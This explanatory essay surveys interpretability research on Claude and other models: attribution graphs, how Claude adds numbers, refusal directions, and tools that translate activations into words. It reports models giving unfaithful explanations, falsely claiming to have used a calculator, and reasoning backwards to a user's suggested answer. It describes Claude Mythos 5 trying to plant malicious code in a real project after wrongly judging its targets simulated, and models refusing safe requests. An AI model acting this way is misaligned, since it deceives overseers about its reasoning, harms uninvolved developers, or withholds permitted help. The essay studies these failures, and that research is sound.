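Each step loses information. Nobody can interpret the error nodes. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph cannot show why a head attended to one word rather than another, and in one French prompt it therefore missed a crucial interaction between "opposite" and "large". The graph also leaves out features that stayed inactive, so it can't show why an expected step did not happen. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases.

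A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and the researchers tested it by altering features in that model. When Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", the graph shows "Dallas" activating "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together promoting "Austin". The researchers replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This works like an interchange intervention and is good evidence that the model uses the intermediate step.

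The same graph has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin" that skips the state. A two-step procedure and a memorised association were both pushing the model towards the same answer. A prompt asking it to imagine that Dallas had moved to California would make them push towards different answers.

Some of the agreement between graph and model comes from the method itself. When the researchers alter a feature, they hold the earlier layers at chosen values, so the effects within those layers have to match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final answer. Changing that answer can require unnaturally strong activations. To make Claude produce a synonym instead of an antonym, they had to activate the synonym features at six times their usual strength.

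Graphs can also suggest which cue matters most. Lindsey and colleagues described a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain under the ribs, and asked Claude which other symptom to check for. Claude answered visual disturbances, and that answer depended on features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that was not named in the prompt. Pregnancy contributed most to those features, followed by blood pressure, and the other symptoms contributed much less. Preeclampsia can also begin after the birth, so a useful contrasting input would describe a woman who had her baby last week. In other medical prompts, the model seemed to combine many heuristics, some less clinically sound than others.

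### How Claude adds two-digit numbers

The attribution graph for 36 + 59 shows two paths that together produce 95. In the path for approximate size, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. In the path for last digits, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

As in GPT-2-XL, the answer's approximate size and last digit are enough to identify it. The model does not need a separate carrying step because the rough estimate already reflects the full size of both numbers.

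The last-digit path amounts to a table of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and a complete table is a general algorithm for finding last digits. The rough path looks more like the bag of heuristics in Llama3-8B. If its estimate were too far from the true sum, the answer should be wrong by exactly ten, as many of GPT-J's wrong answers were. Anyone with access to the model could check this on every addition of two numbers from 0 to 99, since there are only 10,000.

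The last-digit feature also works outside written sums. It was active on a table of astronomical measurements, where an observation that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes should end at minute 45. It was also active on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which belongs to 1995, counting from 1959, the year before the journal's founding. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model changed the year to 1998, which has the same last digit as 9 + 9. This part of the mechanism therefore passes two of the tests for generality, because the model uses the same variable for very different inputs and swapping it has the predicted effect. Researchers have not yet explained how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

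### Self-reports and the London magistrates

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, "carried the 1", and then added the tens, but the graph for this conversation showed the same two paths as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. Training adjusted its weights until its sums came out right, and it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, so its explanations did not have to match its method.

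Graphs like this are incomplete, so the model may also do some carrying that this one doesn't show. But Claude's explanation left out the approximate path, and no reader could have noticed the omission, because the procedure Claude described is correct and would also have produced 95.

According to Hutchinson and Gigerenzer, the short decision tree that predicted magistrates' bail decisions was fitted by Dhami in 2003 to observed court decisions. The magistrates' own account matched the official Bail Act, which tells them to consider factors such as the severity of the crime and whether the defendant has a home, just as Claude's account matched the textbook. Both matches are weak evidence that the official procedure was used, because someone who had only learned to describe it would give the same answer as someone who followed it.

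The evidence that the magistrates misdescribed their reasoning is weaker than the evidence that Claude did, partly because nobody could look inside the magistrates or change one step of their reasoning. The cues in the tree also changed with the sample of decisions used to fit it, and its accuracy on new decisions typically ranged from 85% to 92%. A rival model that used every cue also did well, so the magistrates may have been telling the truth.

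Observing a system's behavior can help show which method it uses, even when nobody can inspect its internals. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer describe how players catch a high ball by running so that the ball's image keeps rising at a constant speed. Players are usually unaware of doing this, but an observer can tell from how they run. Someone who calculated the landing place would run there and wait, whereas players who use the heuristic arrive at the same time as the ball.

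A model's reports about what it knows can also rest on a heuristic. In conversation, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer. These are active by default, and names the model recognises suppress them. A familiar name thus acts as a cue that the model has the answer, which is misleading when the name is famous but the fact is obscure. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous one that he did not write, although it said it did not know when asked about a less famous researcher. When Lindsey and colleagues greatly weakened the features for a familiar name in the Karpathy prompt, the model eventually declined to answer.

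Self-reports still have some value. An October 2025 paper listed on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* found evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. According to RSS Parrot's feed of the *Thread*, a July 2026 paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that Claude has a small set of representations it can report on and reason with, in addition to a much larger volume of automatic processing. If single-step addition is part of that automatic processing, that could explain why Claude could not describe it.

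A model's explanation is better evidence when it changes with the mechanism. For example, an investigator could replace the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9 and ask the model again how it got its answer. If the model still described carrying the 1 from 6 + 9, its explanation would not depend on that feature. Without such a test, a self-report is best treated as one more candidate rule to compare with others on contrasting inputs.

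### Written reasoning and tools

A model that writes out its work can follow a general algorithm even if each step relies on memory. To add 478 and 256, it can write that 8 + 6 is 14, put down the 4 and carry the 1, then do the same for the tens and hundreds to reach 734. Each column requires adding two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are only 200 possible steps. A model that had memorised all 200 could in principle add numbers of any length, because the text records the carry and the current column. Transformers that learned to write down each intermediate state also stayed accurate on longer sequences, as described earlier.

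The question then applies both to the written procedure and to each step in it. The procedure may be general while a step is unreliable, and small errors add up. If a model gets each column right 99.9% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets about 90% of 100-digit sums completely right, but only 37% of 1,000-digit sums. These failures would look like those of a heuristic on long inputs, although the procedure is sound. A calculator removes the errors in the steps, but the model must still recognise that a problem needs the calculator and enter the right numbers, and it could use a misleading cue for either.

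All this assumes that the model's answer depends on what it writes. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude's written reasoning sometimes matched its internal computation and sometimes did not. One problem required the square root of 0.64 as an intermediate step, and the graph showed Claude using the square root of 64, as its written reasoning implied. Another required the cosine of 23,423, which Claude cannot work out directly. In one response it claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

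In a third case, the prompt asked for the same cosine and included the user's final answer, 4. Claude's next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, so it worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Its written steps still looked like a forward calculation leading to 4. The true cosine, with the angle in radians, is about 0.755.

The graphs led to a simple test that doesn't require looking inside the model. If Claude was working backwards, changing the user's answer should change the reasoning. When the researchers tried this, the reasoning consistently ended at whatever answer the user had suggested. In the square-root problem, Claude still calculated correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers had a good idea of what they would find when they chose these problems, so their task was easier than auditing unfamiliar reasoning. The graph also didn't show why the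 model attended to the user's answer, because that depended on the attention mechanism.

Newer models may put less of their reasoning into text. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. He also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If such a model wrote out a general procedure, that would be weaker evidence that it needed the procedure to reach its answer.

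The reasons a model gives for its actions need the same scrutiny as the reasons it gives for its answers. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project whose developers had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often used invalid arguments to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but weaker results. In replays AISI (2026) published in October, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate.

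### Refusals that follow wording instead of harm

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and alarming words are an obvious cue to harm. The cue is misleading in a question such as "How do I kill a Python process?", which is about stopping a computer program. In 2023 Röttger and colleagues built XSTest to test for this problem, with 250 safe requests, many containing words or topics that sound dangerous, and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Both sets are needed, as both halves of HANS are, because a model that never refused anything would score perfectly on the safe requests. For OR-Bench, a 2024 successor, Cui and colleagues used language models to produce about 80,000 requests that seem harmful but are not.

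Some refusals require more than spotting a single word. Claude 3.5 Haiku will write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach or with ammonia, but refuses to write one for using them together, which produces a toxic gas. The model might have worked out the danger, or it might have learned that the two words together are dangerous. Asking it for a label that warns people never to mix the two would help distinguish these possibilities, since the request contains both words but is meant to prevent harm.

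Lindsey and colleagues traced a model's refusals of 200 varied harmful requests. Features for particular dangers fed into more general features for harmful requests, which promoted a refusal. The specific features were mostly active on ordinary text from the first stage of training, while the general ones were mostly active in conversations with a user. The researchers suggest that the model first learned about many separate kinds of harm, and that later training connected them to a shared response. They found several dozen features that consistently influenced refusals, in a structure more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

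A model might therefore wrongly refuse a safe request because it mistakes the request for a harmful one, or it might judge the request correctly and refuse anyway. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that a refusal does not require a harmful request. The paper identified a direction in models' activations associated with refusing. When the researchers added this direction while models processed 100 harmless instructions, the models refused them.

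In 2025 Zhao and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, reported a harmfulness direction separate from the refusal direction. Pushing a model's activity along the harmfulness direction made it treat harmless instructions as harmful. Pushing along the refusal direction tended to make it refuse without changing its judgement of the harm. *HARC* (2026) found a similar separation in five model families. In Llama-3.1-8B the two directions diverged most in the late layers.

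*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) explains how to measure such a direction. The researchers average a model's activations over harmful requests, giving μ_H, and over harmless ones, giving μ_N. The direction is the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1:

r = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖.

A request's harmfulness score is how far its own activations h(x) extend along that direction:

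s(x) = h(x) · r.

Suppose a model has only two activations, with averages of (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The direction is then (1, 0), and a request with activations (1.2, 4) scores 1.2, close to the harmless average. If the model refuses that request, the fault probably lies in the step from judgement to refusal. If a safe request scores 2.9, close to the harmful average, the judgement is probably wrong. According to the paper's title, in the failures it studied in several languages, the models represented the harm but did not act on it.

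The score can also depend on wording. If most of the harmful requests used to find the direction contain violent words and few of the harmless ones do, r will partly measure the presence of violent words. Requests like those in XSTest are a natural test for this, because a direction that tracks harm should give "kill a Python process" a low score.

Researchers' own method of counting refusals can be a heuristic. The 2024 study counted a response as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This would include a reply that began "I'm sorry to hear you're ill" and then gave good advice. The study measured separately whether the content was harmful. The 2026 study on several languages used a language model to judge the responses. Its judgments matched people's on 92.5% of 600 examples, and it more often mistook another response for a refusal than missed a real one.

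### Putting internal activity into words

A complete account of a large model might be more achievable than the apparent difficulty of interpreting its neurons suggests. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. In one older image model, almost no last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% were. As a working hypothesis, Cammarata attributes the earlier difficulty to the old design and weak tools rather than to superposition.

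A reply by testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on models with unpublished designs. Being able to read neurons would also solve only part of the problem. Researchers can name rules for most of the top arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B but still disagree about whether those neurons form one method or many.

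Other researchers have set more modest goals. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress directly. Another approach, which doesn't require a full circuit, is to translate a model's internal activity into language. Anthropic has trained Claude to turn its own activations into readable text. Another tool, the *Jacobian lens*, lists the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. For the question about Dallas, a good reading would include Texas before the model wrote "Austin". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version of the lens that groups similar activations and largely discards the groups that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning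 more reliably than the original did.

Such a translation can be wrong, and like a probe, it may reflect information that the model doesn't use. The agents in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment gained no advantage from tools that describe activations.

In his December 2026 update, Lindsey writes that Anthropic's team has also moved away from its long-standing goal of explaining models completely, because this has proved difficult. The team now favours work that could improve safety within 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. Translating internal activity into words has gone better, and Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring deployed models, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
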